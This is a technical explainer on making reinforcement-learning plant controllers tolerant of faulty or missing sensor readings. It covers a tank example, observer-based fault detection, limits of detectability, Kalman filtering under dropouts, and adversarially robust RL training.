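# Training learned controllers to tolerate corrupted and missing observations

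## Sensor faults, controllers and the ways of testing tolerance

A learned controller is software that sets valves, pumps, motors or flight surfaces by a rule that a machine learning algorithm found instead of one that an engineer wrote. The rule is usually a neural network. Like other automatic controllers, it acts on sensor readings, and sensors drift out of calibration, stick at one value, produce wild numbers or stop transmitting. Engineers can prepare one fixed controller for bad readings in advance (passive fault tolerance), or detect the fault and then change the controller or its inputs (active fault tolerance). Researchers usually test such methods in simulation first, and many stop there, which leaves open how much of the success in simulation carries over to instrument failures in real plants.

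### A tank, a valve and three sensors

Picture a tank 4 m high with a cross-section of 10 m². Liquid flows in at about 20 m³ per hour, depending on the plant upstream, and leaves through a valve. The controller moves the valve to hold the level at 2.00 m, the setpoint. Three instruments report once a minute: a level sensor, a flowmeter on the inlet and a flowmeter on the outlet. The level follows a mass balance,

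*A* · d*h*/d*t* = *q*_in − *q*_out,

where *h* is the true level, *A* the cross-section and *q* the two flows. If 6 m³ per hour more comes in than goes out, the level rises by 0.6 m in an hour.

This is a feedback loop. The sensor measures the level, the controller compares the reading with the setpoint and moves the valve, the level changes, and the sensor measures again. The controller has no access to the actual level, so it can only hold the *reading* at 2.00 m.

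The usual device for the job is a PID controller (proportional, integral, derivative). It takes the error *e*, the reading minus the setpoint, and computes the valve opening from three terms: *K*p·*e*, which responds to the present error; *K*i∫*e* d*t*, which keeps adding to the correction until the error is gone; and *K*d·d*e*/d*t*, which responds to how fast the error is changing. With *K*p at 50 percentage points per metre, a reading 10 cm too high opens the valve by a further 5 points. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) describes PID controllers as dominant in this bottom layer of plant automation. Choosing the three constants is the hard part, and *Reinforcement Learning based Design of Linear Fixed Structure Controllers* (2020) treats it as a nonlinear design problem.

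A model predictive controller (MPC) uses an explicit model, such as the mass balance above, to predict the level over, say, the next half hour for different sequences of valve movements. It finds the sequence with the lowest total penalty, carries out only the first movement, and repeats the calculation a minute later with fresh readings.

### Learning a controller in a simulator

Reinforcement learning does most of its computing before the controller starts running. A programmer writes a simulator of the tank, and a learning algorithm tries valve movements in it and keeps the ones that work.

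Some vocabulary is unavoidable. The *state* is whatever determines what the plant does next, here the true level and the true flows. The *observation* is the set of three readings that reach the controller in a given minute. The *action* is the valve opening, from 0 to 100 per cent. The *reward* scores each minute, for instance as −(*h* − 2.00)², which is zero at the setpoint and −0.04 when the level is 20 cm off. The *policy* is the rule that turns observations into actions. The algorithm looks for the policy with the highest expected sum

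*r*₀ + *γr*₁ + *γ*²*r*₂ + …,

in which the discount factor *γ*, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of later rewards. At *γ* = 0.99 and one step a minute, a penalty 100 minutes away counts for about 37 per cent of the same penalty now. Bloor and colleagues write the problem with costs to minimise instead of rewards to maximise; only the sign differs.

Training runs in episodes. Over many episodes, the algorithm adjusts the network's weights to favour actions that earned more reward, until the policy stops improving. *Aiding reinforcement learning for set point control* (2023), a study of a small rig with one tank above another, drew the starting levels and the target at random between 0 and 10 cm for each simulated episode, which exposed the policy to a wide range of situations.

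In a simulator, the true level is a variable in the program. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning for the Tuning of PI Controllers* (2022), for example, uses a two-tank model that stores the level and its filtered measurement separately. A programmer can therefore compute the reward from the true level while giving the policy a corrupted reading, and fault injection during training usually takes this form. If a policy learned on the plant itself, its reward would come from the same faulty sensor, so it could receive the maximum reward while holding the wrong level.

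If the readings contain the whole state, the latest observation is enough to choose the best action. Bloor and colleagues explain that when the readings are noisy or incomplete, the problem becomes *partially observable*, and the best action may depend on the entire history of readings and valve movements.

A trained policy needs much less computation than an MPC while the plant runs. *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control* (Lawrence, Damarla and colleagues, 2024) rates a trained policy's online computation as negligible and its offline computation as high, and reverses these ratings for the optimisation methods that include MPC. An MPC accepts a limit such as "never above 3.5 m" directly, whereas the paper calls constraint handling in reinforcement learning immature. A PID controller has three constants and one input, whereas a policy can have thousands of weights and use readings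 from all three sensors. The policy could in principle learn to rely on the flowmeters when the level sensor fails, but nothing in training would teach it to do this if the level sensor was always right.

### Types of sensor fault

*Terminology in the Area of Fault Management*, a glossary from the International Federation of Automatic Control (IFAC), defines a fault as an unpermitted deviation of some property from its acceptable condition, and a failure as a permanent loss of the ability to do a required job. A sensor has a fault when its reading differs from the true value by more than its normal noise. A level sensor with a few millimetres of noise that reads 20 cm too high has a fault but has not failed.

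The table takes the tank at 2.00 m, under a PID controller with the valve normally 40 per cent open.

| Fault | What the level sensor sends | What happens to the tank |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | Always 0.20 m too much | The reading returns to 2.00 m and the true level settles at 1.80 m |
| Drift | 0.01 m too much after a day, 0.30 m after thirty | The true level sinks to 1.70 m in a month while the display shows 2.00 m |
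| Stuck value | 1.95 m, whatever the level does | The valve gradually closes; once it is shut, the level climbs 2 m an hour |
| Spike | 2.00, 2.00, 3.50, 2.00 m | The valve swings fully open for a minute |
| Loss | Nothing | The controller needs a substitute value or a fallback rule |
| Intermittent arrival | Readings at minutes 1, 2, 9 and 10 only | With 6 m³ per hour too much coming in, the level rises 7 cm between minutes 2 and 9, unseen |

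A stuck value is the most dangerous of these faults because it breaks the feedback loop. With a bias, the reading still changes when the level does, so the controller still regulates the tank, but at the wrong level. With a stuck value, the integral term keeps acting on an error that no valve movement can remove.

Authors use these names inconsistently. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026) defines drift as a constant offset across the whole input window, which the table calls a bias. *Tureis* (2026), on smart-home sensors, and *Numerical benchmark for damage identification in Structural Health Monitoring* (2026), on sensors used to detect structural damage, both define drift as a deviation that develops gradually. A spike lasts one time step in the forecasting benchmark and several consecutive readings in *Tureis*. A model that passes a "drift" test may therefore never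 have been tested on a growing error, so a fault's formula is a better guide to what was tested than its name.

How long a fault lasts also matters. The structural benchmark simulates spikes as single events and lets most other faults run for between 5 and 25 successive recordings. *A scalable algorithm for identifying multiple sensor faults using disentangled RNNs* (2019) distinguishes permanent, intermittent and transient faults but deals only with permanent ones, on the grounds that a continuous fault leaves a pattern that an algorithm can learn. It names calibration errors as probably the key source of bias and drift. Calibration errors can last beyond 25 recordings, until somebody recalibrates the instrument.

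### Announced and silent faults

For a controller, the shape of a fault often matters less than whether anything marks the reading as bad. Many industrial transmitters send their measurement as a current between 4 and 20 milliamps. On the tank, 4 mA can stand for empty and 20 mA for a level of 4 m, so a level of 2.00 m arrives as 12 mA. NAMUR, an association of automation users in the process industries, recommends a standard for the current that digital transmitters use to signal their own failure (*NE 43 has been revised*, 2021). According to Control Global's *No standard adequately addresses instrument failure modes for security and safety* (2017), a current below 3.6 mA or above 21 mA means a sensor fault. If a cable is cut, the current drops to zero and the control system can immediately mark the reading as invalid, which makes this an announced fault. A float jammed at 1.95 m causes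 a silent fault, because the transmitter sends 11.8 mA, which is within the normal range.

Avizienis et al., in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), make the same distinction between signalled and unsignalled failures. (They use "silent failure" to mean that no output arrives at all, which is nearly the opposite of its meaning here.) They add that the detecting mechanism can raise a false alarm or miss a real loss. Fault detection tries to turn silent faults into announced ones, so it can make both errors. A control system can also turn an announced loss into a silent fault. If it responds to a cut cable by repeating the last good value and drops the warning, the controller receives a silent stuck value.

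A learned controller can receive the announcement of a fault as a *mask*, a list of ones and zeros. For example, (0, 1, 1) means that the level reading is missing and both flows are present. Most training methods for missing sensors hide whole channels and either pass the policy a mask or replace the reading with a conspicuous placeholder, such as zero, so they train the policy on announced faults. A policy trained this way may cope well with (0, 1, 1) but have learned nothing about a false level reading of 1.95 m that arrives with (1, 1, 1).

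Silent sensor faults are common in industrial plants, sometimes with terrible results. On the night of 10 December 2005, a tank was filling with petrol at the Buncefield oil depot in England. According to *Buncefield*, a report by the Competent Authority (Britain's safety and environmental regulators), the level display stopped changing at 03:05 while the petrol kept rising. The three level alarms took their input from the same gauge, so none sounded. An independent high-level switch was inoperable. By 05:37 petrol was spilling from the roof, and the explosion that followed injured more than 40 people.

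A false sensor reading can change over time instead of staying fixed. CSB's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007), from the US agency that investigates chemical accidents, found that in March 2005 an indicator at the refinery showed a falling level in a distillation tower that was overfilling. The transmitter covered only a 5-foot span near the bottom of the 170-foot tower. An operator had closed the outlet valve, so no automatic controller caused the overfilling, but in automatic mode the same reading would have determined how far that valve opened.

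Both sites had information that could have exposed the error. The CSB criticised the control display at Texas City for not adequately showing the imbalance between flow in and flow out. Later versions of the Buncefield gauging system could raise an alarm when level and filling data disagreed, though the supervisors there had no direct flow readings for two of their three pipelines. Comparing level with flow is an example of *analytical redundancy*, which means checking one sensor against others through a model. On the example tank, 20 m³ per hour in and 14 out should raise the level by 10 cm in ten minutes. If the level sensor shows no change, the 10 cm difference, called the *residual*, suggests a stuck sensor or a faulty flowmeter. This check cannot detect a constant bias in the level sensor, because the reading still rises by the correct 10 cm.

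### Kinds of evidence

A mathematical proof covers every case that meets its assumptions, but only those cases. A simulation can repeat a fault thousands of times with the true state on record, but it includes only the physics and faults that somebody programmed. Even the two-tank rig in *Aiding reinforcement learning for set point control* differed from simulation. Its upper tank could overflow, with some of the water landing in the lower one, and its sensors delivered noisy voltages instead of levels. Fault models are also incomplete. The structural benchmark omits sensor mountings that loosen or degrade, among other faults. A benchmark is a simulation or data set with fixed tasks and a common score, which makes rival methods comparable but does not show that its faults resemble those of any particular plant.

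Recorded plant data contain real noise and relations between instruments, so they can test whether a method detects or reconstructs a bad reading. They cannot fully test a controller, because the recorded readings do not change when the controller moves a valve differently from how it was moved during the recording. In a flight test, a real aircraft responds to the controller, with real delays, but the test covers only a few flights and mostly faults that engineers chose and could switch off.

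A plant trial shows whether a controller can run a physical process, but it can show fault tolerance only if a sensor fails during the trial or someone fakes a failure. Few operators would allow a faked failure on a hazardous unit. Plant trials are also scarce. One mainstream plant control system now includes reinforcement learning control, but in 2024 Lawrence and colleagues found few implementations on physical systems, most often on cascaded tanks. *Robust nonlinear set-point control with reinforcement learning* (2023) tested policies on a real pair of cascaded tanks, with a path opened to let water escape from the upper one. This tested tolerance of a process disturbance while the sensors were still working.

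Field failure records show which instruments fail in service and how, but not how a learned controller would have responded. They also depend on people writing the failures down. The Buncefield gauge stuck 14 times in the little more than three months before the explosion, but the site's defects log did not record this.

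## Control theory: when a faulty measurement can be recovered

To correct a false reading, a controller needs a second source of the same information. This can come from duplicate instruments. If a tank has three level sensors and two agree, the controller can reject the third reading. Analytical redundancy uses a model instead, as when comparing level and flow on the example tank. In the 1970s and 1980s, control theorists worked out which faults a model can expose. The limits they found also apply to learned controllers, because a neural network receives the same readings as any other algorithm.

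### Redundancy without duplicate sensors

Chow (1980), in *Failure Detection System Design Methodology*, distinguishes two forms of redundancy. Direct redundancy links simultaneous readings. Two level sensors on one tank should agree, and the readings of four accelerometers should satisfy a fixed linear equation, because space has only three dimensions. Temporal redundancy links readings across time. Chow's example is a vehicle with a speed sensor and an accelerometer: the speed now should equal the speed one time step ago plus the acceleration multiplied by the length of the step. The tank obeys the same kind of equation,

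*h*(*k*+1) = *h*(*k*) + (*T*/*A*)(*q*_in − *q*_out),

where *k* counts the time steps and *T* is the length of one step.

*Redundancy Relations and Robust Failure Detection* (Chow, Lou and colleagues, 1984) gives a method for finding such equations in any linear plant. The model is *x*(*k*+1) = *Fx*(*k*) + *Gu*(*k*) and *y*(*k*) = *Hx*(*k*), where *x* is the state, *u* the known inputs and *y* the readings. If the inputs are zero, a window of successive readings equals the stacked matrix (*H*, *HF*, *HF*², …) multiplied by the state at the start of the window. The method finds a row of weights *w* whose product with that matrix is zero. Applying the same weights to the readings then gives zero whatever the state was. Non-zero inputs add a known amount, which can be subtracted. For the tank, *F* and *H* both equal 1, so the weights are (−1, 1) and the resulting equation is the mass balance.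 The paper proves that every sensor has at least one such relation, so an algorithm can check any sensor against its own past readings, provided the inputs are right.

According to Chow, Lou and colleagues, all failure detection methods exploit relations of this kind, so a method is only as reliable as the relation it uses. Chow compares two relations between an aircraft's acceleration and its velocity. The first, that acceleration is the rate of change of velocity, is exact. The second, through aerodynamic forces, is known only from experiments and can be rather inaccurate. Similarly, the tank's mass balance is close to exact, but the accuracy of a formula for the outflow at a given level and valve opening depends on the valve's condition.

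The 1984 paper ranks relations by how well they tolerate model error. For each of several plausible versions of the plant, it computes the patterns that a window of normal readings can form. A singular value decomposition then finds the weights that come closest to cancelling all these patterns at once. The most tolerant relation may also respond weakly to the fault, so the paper adds a second criterion, which compares the size of the weighted sum of readings in normal operation with its size after a particular failure.

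### From an observer to an alarm

An observer turns such a relation into a running calculation. For the tank, it keeps a predicted reading *ŷ* and updates it every minute:

*r*(*k*) = *y*(*k*) − *ŷ*(*k*),

*ŷ*(*k*+1) = *ŷ*(*k*) + (*T*/*A*)(*q*_in − *q*_out) + *g* · *r*(*k*).

The first line computes the residual *r*. The second line moves the prediction by the measured flows and then corrects it by *g* times the residual, where the gain *g* is between 0 and 1. A Kalman filter is an observer that calculates its gain from the assumed uncertainty of the model and sensor.

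Chow compares three ways of computing the residual for the vehicle, and on the tank they differ only in the gain. The table shows how each responds to a sudden 200 mm jump in the level reading and to a constant error of 0.1 m³ per hour in one flowmeter.

| Gain | Residual after a 200 mm jump in the level reading | Residual from the flowmeter error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 mm for one minute, then zero | Constant at 0.17 mm |
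| 0.1 | 200, 180, 162 mm and so on, below 20 mm after 22 minutes | Settles at 1.7 mm |
| 0 | 200 mm permanently | Grows by 10 mm an hour without limit |

With a gain of 1, the observer compares each reading with the one before it, so a detector that misses the jump in the first minute cannot find it later. With a gain of 0, the prediction uses only the flowmeters after the first reading, so the jump stays visible but flowmeter errors accumulate. Chow suggests restarting the prediction periodically when the noise is low. Intermediate gains keep the accumulated error bounded, but the prediction slowly drifts toward the false reading and almost matches it after 22 minutes.

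The next step is to decide whether a residual is large enough to count as a fault. Chow and Willsky (1984), in *Analytical redundancy and the design of robust failure detection systems*, treat this decision as separate from generating the residual. The simplest rule raises an alarm when the residual exceeds a threshold. Willsky's *A survey of design methods for failure detection in dynamic systems* (1975) also covers statistical tests on a filter's residuals and filters that respond especially strongly to particular failures. The threshold could be zero in a noise-free linear plant, but Sheikhi, Gleizer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Fault Diagnosis in Dynamical Systems* that it must be higher in practice because noise and model error also produce residuals. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases the chance of missing a fault.

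In 1975, Bueno, Chow and colleagues quantified this trade-off in *A Dual-Mode Generalized Likelihood Ratio Approach to Self-Reorganizing Digital Flight Control System*, using a simplified simulation of an F-8 jet. Their detector computed how much better a fault explained a window of Kalman filter residuals than noise alone did. The calculated probability of a false alarm at any one time step was 8.2 per cent at a threshold of 5 and 0.09 per cent at 14. For a tank checked once a minute, that would be about 118 false alarms a day and about one. The higher threshold hardly delayed the detection of large faults. But one modest constant sensor error, which was detected immediately in both test runs at a threshold of 5, took 7 and 9 time steps to detect at 14, and the detector could miss very small errors entirely. The simulations also produced more false alarms than calculated, though each figure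 came from only two runs. False alarms matter more when an alarm changes the controller, because each one then disturbs a plant that has no fault.

### Finding the faulty sensor

The mass balance gives a single residual for the tank. If it exceeds the threshold, the level sensor or either flowmeter may be wrong, or the tank may be leaking. To locate the fault, an engineer needs several residuals that respond to different faults. Suppose the tank has a second level sensor. One observer uses level sensor 1 and the flowmeters, another uses level sensor 2 and the flowmeters, and a third check subtracts one level reading from the other.

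| Sudden fault in | Observer with level sensor 1 | Observer with level sensor 2 | Difference between level sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level sensor 1 | Alarm | Quiet | Alarm |
| Level sensor 2 | Quiet | Alarm | Alarm |
| Inlet flowmeter | Alarm | Alarm | Quiet |
| Outlet flowmeter | Alarm | Alarm | Quiet |

This is a bank of observers. Each level sensor has its own pattern of alarms, but the flowmeters share one. An inlet flowmeter that reads 0.5 m³ per hour too high affects all three residuals exactly as an outlet flowmeter that reads 0.5 m³ per hour too low does. Sheikhi and colleagues state that a bank needs at least as many measurements as faults to separate every fault. The tank meets this condition, with four of each, but the bank still can't separate the flowmeter faults, so the condition is necessary but not sufficient.

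In 1971, R. V. Beard at MIT developed a different method, the detection filter. A plant with several sensors gives a residual with several components, so the residual has a direction as well as a size. Beard's filter is a single observer whose gains make each fault move the residual in its own fixed direction. Sheikhi and colleagues note that this filter handles simultaneous faults less well than a bank of observers, but that the bank places stricter demands on the structure of the plant.

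The information a controller needs about a fault depends on how it can respond. Chow points out that if a backup sensor is available, identifying the failed sensor may be enough. Without a backup, the controller must keep using the faulty sensor, so it also needs the size of the error. When a fault adds 200 mm to the tank reading, the residual in the first minute gives the size of the error, to within the noise. The controller can then subtract 200 mm from every later reading to recover the measurement for as long as the error stays constant.

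### A bias that no algorithm can find

This recovery works only because the observer was running with a good sensor before the jump. Suppose instead that the bias was there from the start. Take a plant with one state and a sensor with a constant bias *b*:

*x*(*k*+1) = *ax*(*k*) + *u*(*k*), *y*(*k*) = *x*(*k*) + *b*.

The number *a* is the fraction of a deviation that remains after one time step if nobody corrects it. Now treat the bias as a second unknown state that never changes, *b*(*k*+1) = *b*(*k*). Two successive readings give two equations:

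*y*(0) = *x*(0) + *b*,

*y*(1) − *u*(0) = *ax*(0) + *b*.

The coefficients form the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (*a*, 1), whose determinant is 1 − *a*. If *a* differs from 1, the equations have one solution, so the readings determine both the true state and the bias. Control theorists call such a state observable. If *a* equals 1, the second equation and every later one repeat the first. The third row, for example, would be (*a*², 1), which is again (1, 1).

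The tank has *a* = 1 when the flowmeters supply both flows. A level of 2.00 m with a correct sensor and a level of 1.80 m with a sensor that reads 0.20 m too high produce the same readings forever, whatever the valve does. A PID controller, an observer and a neural network with a perfect memory all compute their actions from readings and past actions, so each would behave identically in both cases, however much training it had. If small biases were more common than large ones in the training data, a policy could learn to assume a small one, but that assumption would come from the data rather than the tank.

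For values of *a* close to 1, the bias is observable in theory and hard to find in practice. The relation between successive readings leaves the residual

*y*(*k*+1) − *ay*(*k*) − *u*(*k*) = (1 − *a*)*b*.

If the outlet flowmeter is missing and the tank drains by gravity, more liquid leaves when the level is higher, so deviations shrink by themselves. If the outflow varies with the square root of the level, *a* is roughly 0.99 per minute, and a 200 mm bias leaves a residual of 2 mm. Averaging over many minutes can make a 2 mm residual detectable above the noise, but the model must also be accurate, because at a level of 2.00 m a healthy sensor leaves the same residual if the true value of *a* is 0.991 and the model uses 0.99.

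An unknown constant disturbance *d*, such as a leak or a flowmeter error, removes even this possibility. The state equation becomes *x*(*k*+1) = *ax*(*k*) + *u*(*k*) + *d*, and the unknowns are now *x*, *d* and *b*. The matrix for three successive readings has the rows (1, 0, 1), (*a*, 1, 1) and (*a*², *a* + 1, 1). Its determinant is −*a* + *a*, which is zero for every *a*, because a constant disturbance can always cancel the bias's effect on the readings. Suppose *a* = 0.99 and a tank leaks 1.2 m³ per hour while its sensor reads 200 mm too high. The readings are the same as those from an accurate sensor on a tank with no leak and a level 200 mm higher.

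A second, healthy level sensor solves the problem. It gives *x* directly, the difference between the two readings gives *b*, and any rise or fall that the known flows do not explain gives *d*. This works only if we know that the second sensor is healthy. If both sensors may be biased, subtracting one reading from the other gives only the difference between their biases. A manual measurement of the level would also work, but only until the bias changes again.

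Sheikhi and colleagues define a fault as detectable if the readings lie outside the set that a fault-free plant could have produced. The tank's level sensor passes their rank test for detectability because an error that changes over time leaves a residual in the mass balance. But a constant error leaves no residual, so the readings could have come from a fault-free plant. Passing a general test for sensor faults therefore doesn't guarantee that a constant bias can be detected.

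Detectors learned from data have the same limitation. Sheikhi and colleagues describe algorithms that compute a residual directly from recorded inputs and readings, without a model. Principal component analysis, a related approach, describes many correlated sensors with a few underlying variables. For a linear, noise-free plant, the recordings define the same set of healthy behaviour as an exact model if they contain no faults and the inputs varied enough. A constant bias in the tank reading stays inside that set. If the bias was present during the recording, the algorithm will learn it as normal.

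### What a flowmeter can hide

The limit so far concerns perfect flowmeters. Real ones make the problem worse, because they also hide errors that change slowly. Suppose 20 m³ per hour flows through the tank and a flowmeter is accurate to 0.5 per cent of its reading. The flow may then be wrong by

0.005 × 20 = 0.1 m³ per hour.

Over an area of 10 m², this error equals a level change of 10 mm an hour, or 240 mm a day. A mass balance therefore cannot distinguish a level sensor drift of 10 mm an hour from an ordinary flowmeter error. If the two flowmeters have errors in opposite directions, together they could mask a drift of 480 mm a day. The drifting sensor in the earlier table of faults gained only 10 mm a day, 1/24 of the drift that one flowmeter's error could mask, yet it lowered the tank level by 30 cm within a month.

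A sudden jump is different because the flowmeter error has little time to accumulate. In one minute, that error adds up to 0.17 mm, while the jump is 200 mm and the sensor noise is a few millimetres.

A stuck sensor falls between these cases. When inflow and outflow differ, the mass balance soon exposes a frozen reading. When they are equal, the level should stay where it is, so a frozen reading matches the model, and the only clue may be that the reading lacks its usual noise. Sheikhi and colleagues describe a remedy called active diagnosis, in which the controller takes actions chosen to expose a fault. On the tank, it could let out an extra 2 m³ per hour for ten minutes and check that the reading falls by 33 mm. This would expose a stuck sensor but not a constant bias.

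The valve position offers some evidence about slow drift. If the controller holds the tank at 1.80 m instead of 2.00 m, gravity pushes the liquid out less strongly, and the valve has to open further to pass the same 20 m³ per hour. Under the square-root law, and with flow proportional to the opening, it would be about 42 per cent open instead of 40. A partly clogged valve would also have to open further. As with Chow's aircraft, the less certain relation detects a fault that the exact one misses, but it also raises false alarms of its own.

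### Readings that never arrive

A missing reading is easier to handle than a false one if it is identified as missing. An observer can then skip the correction and predict the state from the model alone. How long this remains safe depends on the same number *a*. In an unstable plant, *a* has a magnitude greater than 1, so every deviation grows, including the prediction error.

In 2004 Bruno Sinopoli and colleagues worked out how many readings a Kalman filter needs. Assume that each reading arrives with probability *p*, independently of the others. Let *P* be the expected squared error of the prediction, *Q* the variance of the random disturbances in the plant and *R* the variance of the sensor noise. If a reading fails to arrive, the next error is *a*²*P* + *Q*. If it arrives, the filter reduces the squared error to *R* or less, so the next error is at most *a*²*R* + *Q*. Averaging over both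 outcomes gives

(1 − *p*)*a*²*P* + *Q* ≤ next *P* ≤ (1 − *p*)*a*²*P* + *pa*²*R* + *Q*.

Both bounds multiply the old error by (1 − *p*)*a*². If this factor is below 1, the expected error stays bounded. If it is 1 or more, the expected error grows without limit. The condition for a bounded error is therefore

*p* > 1 − 1/*a*².

For *a* = 1.25, more than 36 per cent of the readings must arrive. The error is still large just above that threshold. With *Q* and *R* both equal to 1, the upper bound settles at about 8 when half the readings arrive and at 26 when 40 per cent do.

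Rare long gaps cause the divergence. Ten missing readings in a row multiply the squared error by about 87. If 30 per cent of the readings arrive, the chance that any given ten are all missing is only 2.8 per cent, but such gaps still contribute 0.028 × 87, or about 2.4 times the starting squared error, to the average. Longer gaps contribute more. Many runs can therefore look fine while the average over all runs is infinite, so a short simulation can easily miss the problem.

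In a stable plant, *a* has magnitude less than 1 and errors fade by themselves. Even if no reading ever arrives, the expected squared error settles at *Q*/(1 − *a*²), so there is no threshold. The sensor is still useful, because without readings the error is as large as the plant's own random variation. The tank, with *a* = 1, is on the boundary between stable and unstable. Any arrival probability above zero keeps its expected squared error bounded, but without readings that error grows by *Q* every minute.

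The threshold also applies to learned controllers. When the noise is Gaussian, no estimator given the same readings has a smaller expected squared error than the Kalman filter, and the error of the best estimate limits how closely any controller can hold a plant to its target on average. Below the threshold, therefore, no policy can keep the expected squared deviation of such a plant bounded, however long it is trained and whatever memory it has.

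The result assumes that the model is exact, that missing readings are flagged to the filter, and that the readings that arrive are correct apart from noise. It therefore doesn't cover faults that corrupt readings without warning. It also assumes that losses are independent, which is the least realistic assumption for a plant, because a cut cable stops every reading until somebody repairs it. Suppose 90 per cent of the readings arrive and *a* is 1.25. If the losses are independent, the arrival rate is far above the filter's threshold of 36 per cent. If they all come in one outage of 100 time steps out of every 1,000, the arrival rate is the same, but the outage multiplies the estimation error by nearly five billion.

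## Reinforcement learning theory: wrong and absent observations

Theorists judge a policy trained by reinforcement learning by its return, the discounted sum of rewards, because it may never compute an explicit estimate whose error they could measure, as engineers can with a Kalman filter. They work out how much return the policy loses when observations are wrong or missing. They mostly assume that wrong readings have the worst error within a fixed limit, and that readings go missing at random and the policy is told when they do.

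### The state-adversarial model

The standard model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process, in which the probability of each new state depends only on the present state *s* and the action *a* that the policy π chooses. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) added an adversary, a function ν that replaces the true state with a false one, ν(*s*), before it reaches the policy. The policy chooses its action from ν(*s*), but the plant's next state still depends on *s*. In the example tank, the adversary can make a level of 2.00 m read 2.02 m, but it cannot add liquid. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) explains that in a robust Markov decision process, the policy instead receives the true state and the plant's behaviour changes for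 the worse.

A set *B*(*s*) limits the false states, for instance to levels within 2 cm of the true one. The adversary need not represent an attacker; it can stand for the worst measurement error that the set allows. The aim is to find the policy that solves

max over π of min over ν of E[*r*₀ + *γr*₁ + *γ*²*r*₂ + …], with ν(*s*) in *B*(*s*).

An ordinary Markov decision process always has one policy that is best from every starting state. Zhang and colleagues proved that the state-adversarial version may have no such policy, using an example with three states in a ring. In each state, the policy can stay or move to the next one. It earns 1 for moving from state 1 or for staying in state 2 or 3, and the adversary may present any state as any other. The table gives the worst-case return at *γ* = 0.99.

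| Policy | From state 1 | From state 2 | From state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move on from 1, stay in 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move on | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Toss a coin | 50 | 50 | 50 |

With true observations, the policy in the first row earns 100 from every state. The adversary reduces this to zero by showing state 1 as state 2 and the other two states as state 1, which makes every action wrong. To guarantee 100 from state 2, a policy must choose to stay regardless of what it observes, but then it earns nothing from state 1, where a policy that chooses by coin toss earns 50. So no policy is best from all three states. The proof covers only policies without memory, and it does not rule out a best compromise when the starting state is known.

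Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*, showed that the conflict disappears if no allowed error changes which action is best, because the ordinary optimal policy is then also the optimal robust one. They argue that few states violate this condition when errors are small and the policy picks from a finite list of actions. If the tank's valve had only the commands "open", "hold" and "close", a 5 mm error would rarely change the best command, but a 20 cm error often would.

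### A bound and the penalty it inspired

If a false reading hardly changes the action, it should do little harm. Zhang and colleagues made this precise with the total variation distance *D*, which is 0 when two action distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. For any fixed policy,

largest loss of return ≤ α · (largest *D* between π(·|*s*) and π(·|*ŝ*), for any *s* and any *ŝ* in *B*(*s*)),

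α = 2[1 + *γ*/(1 − *γ*)²] · (largest absolute reward).

With *γ* = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, α is 19,802, so false readings that shift the action distribution by 1 per cent give a bound of 198. No policy can earn or lose more than 100 in this setting, so the bound is informative only if the shift is less than about 0.5 per cent.

The bound does suggest what to penalise in training. In PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a widely used training algorithm), the network typically outputs a mean action μ(*s*), and the policy draws its action from a normal distribution around that mean with covariance Σ. The penalty is

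½ Σ_*s* max over *ŝ* in *B*(*s*) of (μ(*ŝ*) − μ(*s*))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ(*ŝ*) − μ(*s*)),

where the first Σ is a sum over the states visited in training. For each of these states, the algorithm looks for the false reading that moves the mean action furthest, or computes an upper limit on that movement. It then adjusts the network to make the movement smaller while still earning reward.

The penalty helped a great deal in simulation. On a humanoid robot, the strongest attack cut the return of ordinary PPO from 5,271 to 884, but reduced the penalised policy's return only from 6,624 to 6,074. On a one-legged hopper, the penalised policy's return fell from 3,523 to 1,403, and ordinary PPO's from 3,168 to 734. The evidence for the penalty comes from these scores, not from the theorem. Zhang and colleagues consider a certified return impossible for most reinforcement learning tasks.

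### Training against a learned adversary

The strength of such a test depends on the attack. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021), Zhang, Chen and colleagues found stronger attacks by training the adversary too. If the policy is fixed, the adversary faces an ordinary Markov decision process, so any reinforcement learning algorithm can train it. The adversary observes the true state, its action is the false reading, and its reward is the negative of the policy's reward. Their method alternates between training the adversary against a fixed policy and training the policy against a fixed adversary.

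When the adversary is fixed, the policy faces a partially observable problem, so memory can help. In a small grid world, the adversary could shift the apparent position by one cell. The memoryless policy that is optimal for true readings repeatedly hit a trap, while a controller with eight memory states earned close to the maximum reward. For larger problems, the policy was an LSTM, a recurrent network that carries a summary of past observations forward.

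The next table shows average returns for two simulated robots, the four-legged Ant and the two-legged HalfCheetah. The adversary could change each normalised input by up to 0.15.

| Training method | Ant, no attack | Ant, strongest attack | HalfCheetah, no attack | HalfCheetah, strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 5,687 | −872 | 7,117 | −660 |
| PPO with memory | 5,696 | −513 | 5,609 | −886 |
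| PPO with smoothness penalty | 4,292 | 2,511 | 3,632 | 3,028 |
| Learned adversary and memory | 5,612 | 716 | 5,766 | 2,485 |
| Learned adversary, memory and penalty | 5,359 | 3,765 | 6,157 | 4,806 |

Memory alone gave no protection, because ordinary training did not teach the network to discount its inputs. Combining all three methods gave the best results under attack on both robots. The lowest return found is only an upper limit on the true worst-case return, because a stronger adversary might lower it further.

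### Why one failed instrument is a different problem

In these experiments *B*(*s*) is a norm ball, so every normalised reading may be wrong at once, but each by at most a small number ε. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) calls this the usual choice in related work, and *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) also uses norm balls. Some new training methods still start from the state-adversarial model, including those in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

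A failed instrument has the opposite pattern, with one reading far off and the others correct. If the tank level normally varies with a standard deviation of 10 cm, the hopper's limit of 0.075 standard deviations would allow an error of 7.5 mm. A bias of 20 cm is about 27 times larger.

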